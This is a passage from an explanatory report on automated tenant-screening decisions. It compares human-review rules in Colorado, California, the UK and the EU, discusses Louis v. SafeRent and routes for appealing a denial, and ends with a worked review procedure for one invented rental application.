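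The timetable is a more practical obstacle. The landlord has 30 days after the decision to explain it. The October draft allowed 10 days from a request for review to acknowledge it and 45 days to complete it, and the August draft had the same 45-day limit (Duane Morris' *Colorado’s Proposed Rules Require Meaningful Human Review And Reconsideration Of Employment Decisions* (2026)). An applicant who asked for a review on the day she received her explanation could wait 75 days from the denial for an answer, and the Act does not require the landlord to keep the apartment vacant. The October draft would have required companies to pause the adverse outcome, where possible, while an applicant corrected her data, but it is unclear whether a landlord would have had to hold the unit.

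An applicant can ask for instructions on how to correct inaccurate personal data, but the Act does not require anyone to correct "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". She can have a false eviction record fixed without gaining a right to a new score. The human reviewer therefore has to deal with the old score, and can disregard it if it is based on a record now known to be wrong.

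It also helps to know what the score was. The August draft required landlords to disclose the score and any factor that led to an automatic denial. In one example, a tenant had to pay a deposit of two months' rent because she scored 82 out of 100 for likely property damage. Summaries of the October draft differ on how much of this it kept. National Law Review lists the score and the principal reasons among the required disclosures, while Mondaq reports that the state had removed the separate duty to give principal reasons, though the phrase remained in some examples.

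### Who enforces the Colorado Act, and when

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, so a renter cannot sue over a refused review. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give the landlord 60 days to fix any violation the office considers fixable, unless the landlord violated the Act knowingly or repeatedly. A landlord who refused a review could therefore often avoid a penalty by conducting one two months later, when the apartment may already have a new tenant.

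The attorney general's office is also unlikely to pursue many landlords. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave it $46,190 and assumed that the work across all the industries the Act covers would require an additional 0.4 of a full-time employee. The office has said that it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that this statement doesn't bind the office or define "egregious" or "intentional". He asked for at least twelve months between publication of the final rules and the first duties under them.

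The Act gives renters somewhat more help in discrimination cases, which they can still bring under existing Colorado law. A court must divide fault between the landlord and the screening company, and the screening company can be liable if the landlord used the product as intended and its output materially influenced the decision. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination onto the other. In the Arroyo case, by contrast, the landlord's control over the decision protected CoreLogic from liability under federal law.

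The Colorado Department of Law adopted the rules on November 19, 2026, but they still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general, and they become final 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that the AI company xAI has challenged the Act in federal court. An order in that case gives xAI 28 days from the rules' adoption, until about December 17, to ask the judge to block the law. The attorney general may not enforce the Act until 14 days after the judge rules on that motion. The duties begin on January 1, 2027, but a landlord who ignores them may face no consequences for some time.

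### California: analysis as a way out

California's regulations on automated decisions also apply from January 1, 2027. They cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) sets out the three-part test for that involvement. The reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyze it and any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

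These conditions resemble Colorado's, but in Colorado a qualified reviewer is something the applicant can request, while in California the applicant has no rights under the regulations if the landlord already has such a reviewer. A landlord without one must tell applicants about the software before using it, explain on request how the software reached its output, and let them either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

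A reasonable argument for California's approach is that a landlord who wants to avoid the regulations must have someone analyze the application before denying it, while the apartment is still vacant. This would benefit every applicant, including those who wouldn't think to ask for a review. In Colorado, the manager's one-minute confirmation remains lawful for applicants who don't complain.

But the approach assumes that an applicant needs no protection once a person has analyzed her file, and the experiments give good reason to doubt that. The participants at the University of Washington read the resumes and still followed biased recommendations. A careful reviewer can also mistake someone else's record for the applicant's. In both cases the applicant would benefit from an explanation and an appeal, but under California's regulations she would lose both because a human reviewer was involved.

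The landlord also first decides whether its own staff were involved enough. If it decides they were, the applicant receives no notice and may never learn that there was anything to dispute. Colorado largely avoids this problem by presuming that an automated output mattered to any decision that matches it.

California's regulations are narrower in another way too. They cover the "provision or denial" of housing, so a higher deposit may fall outside them.

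### The United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement"

The United Kingdom rewrote its rules on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Under Article 22A of the UK's data protection regulation, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. Profiling means the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability or financial situation, and a tenant risk score is a clear example.

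A UK landlord may make solely automated decisions about applicants, with tighter limits if the decisions rely on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. For significant decisions, Article 22C says the landlord must give the applicant information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards do not apply if a person was meaningfully involved from the start, but the rest of data protection law does.

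Unlike Colorado's Act, Article 22A does not list the qualities of a meaningful reviewer, though the government can define them further by regulation. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's regulator, had already told organizations in its AI guidance under the earlier law that reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, must weigh all the available data, and must not just routinely apply the output. By that standard, the manager who opened nothing was not meaningfully involved.

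The reference to profiling should help applicants in close cases. A manager whose view of an applicant comes almost entirely from a risk score contributes less to the decision than one who started with the application, even if both spent ten minutes on it. But the article only requires people to consider the extent of profiling and does not define how much is too much.

### The European Union: when the score is the decision

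Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation starts with a stricter rule, giving people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

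Because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, companies might be tempted to have an employee approve whatever the computer produced. European regulators warned in 2018 guidance that companies could not avoid the article by fabricating human involvement. They said the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, should consider all the relevant data, and must provide more than token oversight.

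In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled out another way of avoiding the article. The case began when a lender refused a loan to a German woman after receiving her score from SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued, much as CoreLogic did in Connecticut, that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

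The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. The judges were concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The credit agency could then refuse to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank would be unable to explain the score because it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

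A lease is a contract, so the same reasoning should apply to a tenant screening company whose score landlords follow closely. If it does, the company would need one of the three exceptions to produce the score. The judgment also makes acceptance rates legally important, which they were not in the CoreLogic case. In the EU, the case against a company that produces a score rests mainly on proof that landlords almost never depart from it.

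The court did not say how often a landlord must follow a score to draw on it strongly, and a rate alone could mislead. A landlord who reads every file might agree with an accurate score 95 percent of the time, while one who ignores the files might agree only 80 percent of the time because they also reject people for reasons the score left out. A court should ask how much the score influenced decisions, which would require looking at cases where the file supported a different decision from the score.

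The Court of Justice has also limited companies' use of trade secrets to avoid explaining automated decisions. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable explanation of the procedure and principles applied to her data. A company that believes this would expose a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the person's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. In Colorado, a landlord that withholds a trade secret only has to tell the applicant that it has done so.

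In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as a list of conditions under which solely automated decisions are allowed, rather than a right not to be subject to them. The proposal would also make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would make it easier for landlords and screening companies to rely on the contract exception, though applicants could still ask for human intervention. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both approve the change before it becomes law.

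### Which landlords and screening reports are exempt

California's general privacy law exempts many landlords because it covers only businesses that have annual revenue of about $28 million or more, handle personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. An owner of ten apartments meets none of these thresholds. Colorado's Act covers nonprofits and has no such thresholds, so the owner of a single rented house who follows a purchased recommendation has the same basic duties as a national company. The landlord's size can still affect whether a review is commercially reasonable.

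Colorado's Act probably exempts public housing authorities, since a letter the state published with its October draft says the Act does not apply to state and local governments. The UK and EU rules have no general exemption for small landlords.

The most important exemption comes from federal credit-reporting law and affects the two states differently. The California Consumer Privacy Act does not apply to the use of consumer reports to the extent that the Fair Credit Reporting Act already regulates that use. A tenant screening report is a consumer report, and a score that a screening company sells with it usually is too. A California landlord who rejects an applicant because of either is therefore probably outside the new regulations, even if no person reviewed the decision. The regulations matter more when a large landlord itself runs software on information from its own applicants.

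Colorado's Act contains no such exemption for human review. Financial companies asked for one at the October hearing, noting that the state's general privacy law already exempts activity under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That exemption may still affect the right to correct data, because the new Act ties this right to the privacy law and appears to lift only some of its exemptions. If so, an applicant with a false record would have to dispute it with the screening company under federal law, but she could still ask the landlord for a human review.

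Colorado's notice also overlaps with the federal adverse action notice. Under the August draft, a landlord who already had to send the federal notice could add Colorado's information to it instead of sending two. The statute gives this option only to creditors. Landlords might also argue that federal law overrides Colorado's disclosure rules, because it limits the states' power to regulate adverse action notices. That argument would be harder to make against the human review requirement, because federal law does not require or regulate such review.

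### One minute with a "decline"

The manager at the start of this section had the authority to accept the applicant, but she considered only the output. The table assumes that no exemption applies.

| | Does her minute keep the decision outside the rules? | What the applicant can get |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | No. She saw the recommendation and her decision matched it. | An explanation, instructions for correcting data, and a human review if commercially reasonable |
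| California | No. She did not analyze any other relevant information. | Notice before the landlord uses the software, an explanation, and either an opt-out or a human appeal |
| United Kingdom | Probably not. Her involvement was not meaningful. | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
| European Union | Probably not. The score may also count as a decision if landlords draw strongly on it. | Protection from the decision unless an exception applies, and usually human intervention if one does |

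None of the four definitions sets a minimum time, and a minute could be enough in an easy case. If the software declined an applicant because her income was below the limit, a manager who compares the income figure with her pay stubs has analyzed the relevant evidence. A minute is too short to review a denial based on an eviction case, because finding the docket takes about that long.

The four approaches differ more if the manager actually reviews the file. Suppose she opens the docket, spends ten minutes on the file, misreads "dismissed without prejudice" as a judgment against the tenant, and declines the applicant. In California and probably the UK, her review takes the decision outside the rules, and the applicant loses the appeal that might have exposed the mistake. In the EU, the landlord's decision is probably no longer solely automated, although the applicant may still have a claim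 against the company that produced the score. In Colorado, the applicant can most likely still ask for a review, unless the landlord shows that the recommendation made no real difference.

Colorado's version is therefore the most useful to an applicant whose reviewer was careful but wrong. However, the statute does not require a different person to do the second review, so the same manager could read the same docket and repeat the mistake. A housing provider can easily prevent this by giving the file to someone who has not seen it.

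## Appeals after a denial: Louis v. SafeRent, report disputes and public housing hearings

In 2021 Mary Louis asked a property manager in Massachusetts to have a person review her rental denial, which was based on a risk score. An employee refused four minutes later. Louis sued, and *Louis v. SafeRent* ended in a settlement that restricts the use of SafeRent's scores for applicants with housing vouchers but does not give them a right to appeal. Colorado's law lets renters request roughly the kind of review Louis wanted, starting in 2027.

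### Two applicants and two property managers

A housing authority pays about 69 percent of Louis's rent through a voucher. Her story comes from the National Consumer Law Center's *Amended Complaint* (2022), which quotes her emails with Metropolitan Management Group, which managed the complex in Malden where she wanted to live. The allegations never went to trial, but emails quoted with their dates and times are fairly good evidence of what the company told her.

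On May 27, 2021, an employee wrote to Louis that the company's screening service "has denied your tenancy" because her SafeRent score was too low. The score runs from 200 to 800. The plaintiffs say it reflects credit history, debts unrelated to rent, and evictions, but not the voucher. *Landmark Case Challenges AI in Housing*, a secondhand account that credits The Guardian, reports that Louis scored 324 and needed 443. The employee attached a report and told her to call the screening company if she had questions or thought the information was wrong.

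Louis wrote back on July 6 at 10:17 a.m. She offered employment references and references from two landlords to show that she had paid her rent on time or early for at least 16 years. At 10:21 the same employee replied that "we do not accept appeals and cannot override the outcome of the Tenant Screening." The employee invited her to apply again when she felt the result would be different. Louis eventually rented a less desirable apartment that cost $200 more a month.

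Metropolitan told Louis that it could not change the result. The employee may have had no authority to depart from the score, but somebody at Metropolitan almost certainly could have overridden it. SafeRent's customers choose the minimum score themselves, although the plaintiffs alleged that these customers relied on SafeRent's guidance and did not know how it calculated the scores. Fortune (2024) reports that SafeRent's lawyers argued the company was not liable because landlords made the final decision.

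Monica Douglas, the other named plaintiff, applied to a different company, Corcoran Management, which used the same product. It rejected her in July 2021 over her credit history and a landlord-tenant court record. She appealed by letter, explaining that her landlord had evicted her because he wanted the apartment for a relative, and that she had more than 26 years of good rental history with an earlier landlord. She received a refusal dated August 26. In early September she tried again with help from City Life/Vida Urbana, a housing advocacy group, and Corcoran eventually accepted her. She had applied in order to leave a building where there had been a shooting, and she stayed there until November 14, almost four months after the first denial.

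Her success weakens the plaintiffs' broader claim that SafeRent effectively controlled the decision, because Corcoran admitted her despite the score. Her eviction and rental history had not changed between August and September, so the reason for the reversal is unclear. The second appeal may have included better documents, or Corcoran may have taken it more seriously because an organization supported it. Either way, an applicant who gave up after the first refusal would have lost the apartment.

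The National Consumer Law Center also quotes letters and emails that show how little some leasing staff knew about the denials they announced. Corcoran wrote that its "Leasing Manager does not receive the detailed credit information" when she runs the screening. Someone at another property said that CoreLogic sent a number and staff went ahead if it was high enough, adding, "We really don't need to know anything else". An employee with so little information can't check a denial or judge an appeal against it. The plaintiffs' lawyers chose these quotations, so they don't show how common the arrangement is.

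### What the settlement changed

SafeRent and Metropolitan asked the court to dismiss the case. The federal government filed a statement of interest in January 2023, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*. Like Louis's lawyers, the government argued that a screening company could be held accountable for its algorithm's role in access to housing. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the housing discrimination claims proceed against both companies, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. She dismissed only the claims against SafeRent under the state's consumer protection law. Her ruling did not establish that the score was discriminatory.

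The plaintiffs and SafeRent settled in March 2024. Under the *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2.275 million. Up to $1.1 million of this was for the plaintiffs' lawyers, and the court later awarded them all of it. The other $1.175 million had to cover administrative costs and $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas. The rest was for voucher holders whom Massachusetts landlords had turned down because of their scores.

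The terms on scores will probably affect more people than the money. For five years, the rules depend on which version of SafeRent's score the landlord uses. Reports that use the "affordable" version cannot include a score or a recommendation based on one, so the landlord receives only the underlying information. To get a score from the "market" or "no-credit" version, the landlord must certify that the applicant is not using a voucher. Without that certification, the landlord again receives only the underlying information. SafeRent must also teach its customers the difference between the versions. These terms had to take effect within a year of signing, so they should last until about early 2030. They apply nationwide, according to an article posted by Cohen Milstein, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

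SafeRent can, however, offer a new score for voucher holders if the National Fair Housing Alliance, or another organization acceptable to both sides, finds it valid for them. It can also keep passing on ordinary credit scores, such as FICO scores, if it names the company that supplied them. It generally has no duty to investigate whether an applicant has a voucher, so a landlord's false certification could go unnoticed.

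If Louis applied to one of SafeRent's customers today, a manager would probably see her debts, and perhaps a credit score, instead of a SafeRent score. The manager could still reject her because of them, and the settlement would not require anyone to read her references. The change may help, though, because landlords in So's experiment tended to accept more applicants with records when no score was shown. But those applicants all had fair credit scores, so the result may not apply to people whose main problem is debt.

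No court decided whether either company had broken the law. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and the *Final Approval Order* (2024), issued by the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts on November 20, provides that the settlement is not evidence or an admission of liability. The agreement is with SafeRent alone, and the order dismisses only the claims against SafeRent, although the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes the settlement as resolving the claims against Metropolitan too. The case therefore leaves open whether a landlord may refuse to hear any appeal from a voucher holder.

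### A dispute, a reconsideration or a hearing

Metropolitan referred Louis to the screening company, which could have done little for her because a dispute under the Fair Credit Reporting Act concerns whether information is accurate and complete. Louis accepted that her credit history was less than ideal. She argued that her voucher and 16 years of rent payments were better evidence of whether the landlord would receive the rent, and only the landlord could act on that argument.

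Applicants for public housing or vouchers have a third route, because they can ask the housing authority for an informal review or hearing if it turns them down.

| | Dispute with the screening company | Reconsideration by the landlord | Review or hearing at a housing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The screening company | The landlord, sometimes the same employee | The housing authority; for vouchers, someone who did not make or approve the first decision |
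| What the applicant can show | Evidence that a record is wrong, incomplete or not hers | Whatever the landlord agrees to consider | Evidence that the record is wrong, or reasons it should not count |
| How long it takes | Usually 30 days, sometimes 45 | No general federal deadline | Depends largely on the authority |
| What she can win | A corrected report | The apartment, another one, or better terms | Eligibility for public housing or a voucher |

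The Fair Credit Reporting Act usually gives the screening company 30 days to investigate a dispute, and up to 15 more if the applicant sends relevant information during the investigation. The company must correct or delete anything it finds inaccurate or cannot verify, and tell her the result within five business days of finishing. If she asks, it must also notify landlords who received the report in the previous six months. But these rules don't require a landlord to reopen her application or obtain a new score based on the corrected record.

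Winning a dispute can leave an applicant no better off. An attorney in Virginia told Wu and colleagues about a client with a 13-year-old conviction, in a state where companies could report such records for only seven years. The screening company deleted the conviction after the attorney disputed it. According to the attorney, the company then called the client's former landlords, added the negative information they supplied to her report, and urged the new landlord to reject her. Another attorney, in Washington State, said companies often mark a former landlord's charges as "disputed" but leave them on the report.

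Reconsideration is the most flexible route, since a landlord can look at a court order, a reference, a voucher or an account of an illness. But the landlord can also refuse to look at anything, as Metropolitan did. An applicant outside Colorado generally depends on the landlord's policy, unless a local law or the terms of a housing subsidy give her more rights.

HUD's rules give applicants to housing authorities stronger rights to contest a denial. An authority that finds someone ineligible for public housing must tell her why and give her an informal hearing if she asks. An applicant who is refused a voucher can object in writing or in person, and the authority must give her its final decision with reasons. The reviewer may not be the person who made or approved the first decision, or that person's subordinate. If the refusal is based on a criminal record, the authority must also give the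 applicant a copy of the record and let her dispute its accuracy and relevance. A dispute with a screening company covers only accuracy, but Louis and Douglas wanted to argue about relevance.

These rights apply to the housing authority's decisions. Louis already had her voucher, and Metropolitan, which rejected her, was a private landlord, so she could not challenge its decision at a housing authority hearing. Voucher holders who have passed a public agency's screening, where they had a right to be heard, can therefore still be rejected by a private company's screening without any such right.

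HUD's handbook for privately owned buildings with certain federal subsidies gives a rejected applicant 14 days to respond in writing or ask for a meeting. An employee who took no part in the first decision must hold the meeting, and the owner must send a final answer within five business days. HUD's *Program Requirements and Best Practices Regarding Denial of Admission*, which addresses the same kind of housing, warns that tenant screening reports often contain inaccurate criminal, eviction and credit information.

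No national figure appears to exist for how often these reviews or hearings reverse a denial. Such a figure would be useful but hard to interpret on its own. If a housing authority reversed 60 percent of the denials it reviewed, its reviewers might be unusually open-minded, its first decisions might be careless, or only applicants with strong cases might be requesting reviews. To help readers tell which explanation is right, the authority would also have to publish how many applicants it denied, how many requested a review, and what new evidence they brought.

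The little evidence available comes from advocates' comments. A nonprofit attorney in Virginia told Wu and colleagues that the required hearing gives applicants for subsidized housing a better chance to explain themselves "to someone who can consider it." But an attorney in Florida wrote that even subsidized providers typically consider hardship in depth only when an advocate intervenes. Both can be right, because a hearing gives applicants someone to talk to, but they still have to know that they can ask for one and what to bring.

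### What landlords do when an applicant disputes a record

The Law Center's survey asked advocates what they had seen landlords do when a tenant disputed a record while her application was pending. Of the 139 who answered, 86 percent had seen a landlord ignore the dispute and reject the applicant or rent to someone else. Twenty-seven percent had seen a landlord disregard the disputed record or treat the dispute as a mitigating factor, 17 percent had seen one wait for the screening company's answer, and 6 percent had seen one contact the company about the dispute. These percentages are shares of advocates, who could choose several answers, so they don't show how often landlords respond in each way.

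A second question was about tenants who had gotten a report corrected. Of the 129 respondents, 66 percent had seen a correction come after the apartment was gone, and 33 percent had seen a landlord still refuse to consider the applicant. Twenty-seven percent had seen a landlord reassess the applicant for another apartment, and 18 percent for the same one. Twenty-eight percent had never seen a tenant get an error corrected.

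The comments suggest several reasons for landlords' reluctance. An attorney in South Carolina wrote that property managers say they have to go with the report. One in Oklahoma wrote that most landlords reject anyone who owes money to a former landlord, whether or not the tenant disputes the debt. One in Ohio wrote that the market is so tight that a landlord who accepts that a dispute is genuine will still go to the next applicant. Only the first reason has much to do with deference to the software. The second is a blanket screening policy, and the third is a business decision that would make as much sense if a person had done all the screening.

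An attorney in Virginia offered a more psychological reason, that some landlords become committed to a denial once they have made it and lose sight of their reasons. This is one lawyer's impression, but it is a good argument for having someone else decide the appeal.

Legal aid lawyers in one Louisiana office have largely stopped relying on disputes for this purpose. One of them wrote that they frequently send additional information straight to the landlord, because the dispute process is too far removed from the decision and the landlord is likely to choose another applicant during the dispute.

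### When the corrected report arrives too late

A timeline shows why that office's approach makes sense. Suppose an applicant's report lists an eviction case but omits that the court dismissed it. The landlord turns her down, and she responds quickly. The dates before day 40 are assumptions, while the last two follow from the Act's ordinary deadlines.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The landlord declines the application and names the screening company |
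| 3 | The applicant asks the company for her report |
| 10 | The report arrives, and she sends the company the court's dismissal order |
| 14 | The landlord rents the apartment to someone else |
| 40 | The company finishes its investigation and corrects the record |
| 47 | The company's notice of the result reaches her |

The company has met every deadline and the report is now accurate, but the apartment was rented to someone else a month ago. The applicant can use the corrected report elsewhere, which helps especially if many local landlords buy reports from the same company. She may have to pay another application fee to apply to the same landlord again.

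A voucher holder may lose the voucher as well as the apartment. According to the plaintiffs in Louis's case, tenants initially have 120 days to find a home, after which they need an extension that the housing authority may refuse. The dispute in this example would use almost two-fifths of that period. The National Consumer Law Center alleges that the time limit discourages voucher holders from applying where they expect a denial.

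Holding the apartment until the dispute was over would solve the applicant's problem, but if the rent is $2,000 a month, keeping it empty from day 14 to day 47 would cost the landlord about $2,200. It would also keep out the next applicant, who might need a home just as badly, and the company might find that the record was right. Few landlords would agree to this, and it would be hard to justify requiring it for every dispute. The industry wants less delay. The National Apartment Association's *HUD Announces Key Fair Housing Updates* lists a shorter period for applicants to dispute inaccurate information among the association's requests.

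But the landlord does not have to wait for the screening company. If the landlord had sent the applicant a copy of the report on day 0, she could have sent back the dismissal order on day 1, and an employee could have checked it against the court's website by day 3. Three days of lost rent come to about $200, and in this example the landlord would not have lost even that, because it took 14 days to find another tenant. The formal dispute could continue in the meantime, so that the error would not appear in the report sent to the next landlord.

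A short hold works best when the applicant can resolve the problem with one document. Three days may not be enough if the question is whether a court record belongs to her or to someone with a similar name, or if a distant court is slow to send a certified copy. In those cases the landlord can instead promise her the next comparable apartment. A complex with 300 apartments where 40 percent of tenants leave each year has about ten vacancies a month. If a quarter of those were the kind she applied for, she would typically wait a few weeks at most after winning her appeal.

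This promise places little burden on a landlord that keeps the original application open and charges no second fee. It is less useful from someone who owns a single rental house, where a short hold may be the only way to make an appeal worthwhile. In the survey comments, an attorney in Virginia wrote that after a successful dispute many landlords offer to run the application again if the apartment is still available or if it is in a large complex with frequent vacancies. Running it again does not reserve a place for the applicant, however, since somebody else may be ahead of her by then.

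### What an appeal needs

An applicant can contest the reason for a denial only if she knows what it is. Douglas could explain her eviction because the court record was one of the stated grounds for her denial. Louis learned that her score "was lower than is permissible", but not which debt had mattered or what would have changed the result. A useful notice would name the record, its date and the rule applied, for example "eviction case filed in March 2023, no outcome listed, our criteria exclude judgments within five years". The applicant would then see that the landlord needed the outcome of the case.

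Forty-eight percent of the advocates surveyed by Wu and colleagues said private landlords rarely or never provided the required adverse action notice, compared with 18 percent for subsidized providers. The researchers also found that neither kind of landlord was likely to give applicants copies of the information it had received.

The applicant and the reviewer both need to see the full record. A summary such as "landlord-tenant court record" does not show whether the case was hers, how it ended, or whether the landlord sued over unpaid rent or because he wanted the apartment back. If the vendor's settings hide the record from leasing staff, the appeal has to go to someone who can open it. Attaching a copy to the denial would save the applicant the week she spent waiting for the report in the timeline above.

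The reviewer should not be the person who made the first decision. In Louis's case, the employee who announced the denial also refused the appeal. Even if that employee had been willing to read the references, agreeing with Louis would have meant admitting that the first answer was wrong. HUD's voucher rules exclude both the first decision-maker and that person's subordinates, who may be reluctant to contradict their boss. A small leasing office could send the file to another property or to the regional office. But a new reviewer is not enough if that person also has to treat the minimum score as final.

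Both the applicant and the landlord need deadlines. An applicant who must respond within a day may not be able to reach the court in time, while a landlord with no deadline can rent the apartment to someone else before answering. HUD's handbook for subsidized buildings gives applicants 14 days, which is generous but makes sense where there is a waiting list. In a private building that fills an apartment within two weeks, holding the apartment while the applicant has a few days to respond and the reviewer a day or two to decide would often protect the applicant better than a longer period with no hold.

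Disability can affect an appeal in two ways. An applicant may need a change in the procedure, such as more time, a phone call instead of a form, or permission for a relative to act for her. Carmen Arroyo's fourteen-month wait included a long argument with CoreLogic over the papers that would let her see her son's file. An applicant may also need an exception to the criteria because a disability explains the record or makes it irrelevant. The Fair Housing Act requires landlords to make reasonable accommodations for people with disabilities, so a landlord with a policy of refusing every appeal risks breaking the law when an appeal includes such a request. A denial notice should therefore explain how to ask for an accommodation, and staff should know that a request doesn't have to use the word "accommodation".

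Language matters because most of an appeal happens quickly and in writing. A tenant who reads little English may not understand that the notice gives her three days to respond, or that the landlord needs to see the word "dismissed" on her court papers. Translated notices are cheap for a company that sends the same form many times. An interpreter costs more, but a reviewer who misunderstands the applicant's explanation can't weigh it properly. Advocates often make up for these failures. Several told Wu and colleagues that tenants who had survived domestic violence almost always needed an advocate's help to use their legal protections, so an applicant on her own may be unable to use a procedure that looks complete on paper.

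### HUD's 2024 guidance on tenant screening

HUD's fair housing office recommended much of this in its April 29, 2024 guidance on tenant screening, which also covered screening with artificial intelligence. HUD (2024) accepted that landlords have a legitimate interest in choosing tenants who will pay their rent, and explained how landlords and screening companies could pursue it without discriminating. According to the National Consumer Law Center's summary, *HUD Takes Aim at Discriminatory Practices by Tenant Screening Companies*, the guidance advises landlords who deny an application to give detailed reasons and copies of the reports they used. It also advises them to let applicants challenge inaccurate records, and to let them explain accurate records that are misleading or outweighed by other facts.

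The last recommendation is the most valuable, because it covers applicants like Louis and Douglas, whom the ordinary dispute process cannot help. It is useful however good the scores are, because even an accurate score leaves out some facts, and often only the applicant knows them.

HUD's tenant screening guidance is probably still in effect, but its position is weak. HUD has published two lists of fair housing documents that it withdrew in September 2025, and the screening guidance is on neither. *Notification of Withdrawal of Fair Housing and Equal Opportunity Guidance Documents* (HUD, 2026) lists eight documents, including guidance on housing advertisements on digital platforms that HUD issued on the same day as the screening guidance. *HUD Publishes Federal Register Notice Announcing Withdrawal of Additional Agency Guidance Documents* (Williams, 2026) lists thirteen more, which HUD announced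 in July. These include the 2016 guidance on criminal records that WinnResidential received shortly before it rejected Mikhail Arroyo.

HUD is still reviewing its other guidance and, under its stated criteria, seems likely to withdraw the screening document. Its fair housing office has decided to withdraw any guidance that is not prescribed by statute, is inconsistent with the law, or does not reduce the compliance burden. No statute appears to prescribe the screening guidance, and its advice to send applicants more documents and hear their objections adds work for landlords. The guidance also explains how screening can have an unjustified discriminatory effect, but HUD has proposed deleting its disparate impact rule, which covers such effects.

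Both lists also include guidance on people with limited English. Withdrawing it removes a federal explanation of what language access requires, but not the law against national origin discrimination. Withdrawing the screening guidance would not repeal the Fair Housing Act either, and HUD points out in its notice that people can still sue within two years of a discriminatory housing practice. But the screening guidance was never binding, so a landlord that gives a one-line reason and refuses all appeals does not break the law merely by ignoring it. An applicant who sues has to show that the refusal violated the Act or another law.

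## A review procedure worked through for one rental application

Before denying an application, a housing provider can do much of the work that an appeal would require. The procedure below shows how, using an invented applicant, Ana Torres. Nobody has tested the whole procedure in a leasing office, so some steps are based on experiments in other jobs and others mainly on judgment.

Torres applies for an apartment that rents for $1,800 a month. The screening report lists a 2023 eviction filing with no outcome, labels her high risk and recommends declining her. The screening company matched the record by name alone. Upturn describes a similar real report, a sample from National Tenant Network that shows "Does Not Meet Criteria" in bold red type, apparently because of one eviction filing.

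The provider's written criterion excludes applicants against whom a court has entered an eviction judgment in the past five years. Filings that ended without a judgment don't count.

### From the court record to the decision

The reviewer reads Torres's application and the court record first, while the software hides the score and the recommendation. She writes down a provisional answer before seeing them. In a consultation draft, the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) warns that people tend to anchor on whatever they see first, and that a red risk score can suggest guilt by its color alone. (The authority issued its guidelines that July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).) The hiring experiments did not properly test this order, so the step rests partly on judgment.

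She then checks whether the record belongs to Torres. The docket gives no date of birth, but it names the rented property, an apartment on Pine Street. Torres's application lists her addresses only since 2024, so the reviewer still can't tell whether the record is hers. The best evidence for this step comes from the Allegheny County hotline, where staff who could open the underlying records caught many wrong scores.

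Next she reads how the case ended. The docket lists it as "dismissed without prejudice", which means the court ended the case but the landlord may sue again. In a later entry, the landlord asks the court to reopen the case, and no ruling follows. Some landlords in So's experiment may have mistaken a dismissal for a judgment, so the office keeps a one-page glossary of local court terms. No one has tested whether a glossary prevents such mistakes, but it takes little effort to make.

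The criterion is only whether a court has entered a judgment against Torres, and the reviewer has found none so far. She does not consider whether Torres seems like a good tenant, because the European professionals who judged applicants on general impressions chose no better than chance.

The request to reopen the case leaves some doubt, so she emails Torres a copy of the record. She asks whether Torres lived on Pine Street in 2023 and, if so, whether she has papers showing how the case ended. The office holds the apartment for two business days. Torres replies that evening with a lease for a different address covering all of 2023. The Dutch authority suggests contacting people about unusual or missing information, but warns that asking them can be a burden, so the reviewer asks only for facts that could change the decision. If the docket had shown a dismissal and nothing after it, she could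 have accepted Torres without asking.

Now she opens the recommendation to decline. It could have drawn on something she missed, such as a second eviction case, but here it adds nothing. Unlike WinnResidential's on-site manager, she has the authority to overrule it and accept Torres.

Her note reads, "2023 filing matched on name only. Docket shows dismissal, no judgment. Lease shows applicant lived elsewhere." She attaches the docket and the lease because people can misremember what they checked, as the airline pilots did. ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, recommends logging each override with its reasons. This office also requires a reason when the reviewer agrees with the software, to avoid the imbalance in RealPage's pricing software. She also reports the bad match to the screening company, which may keep it from reaching the next landlord.

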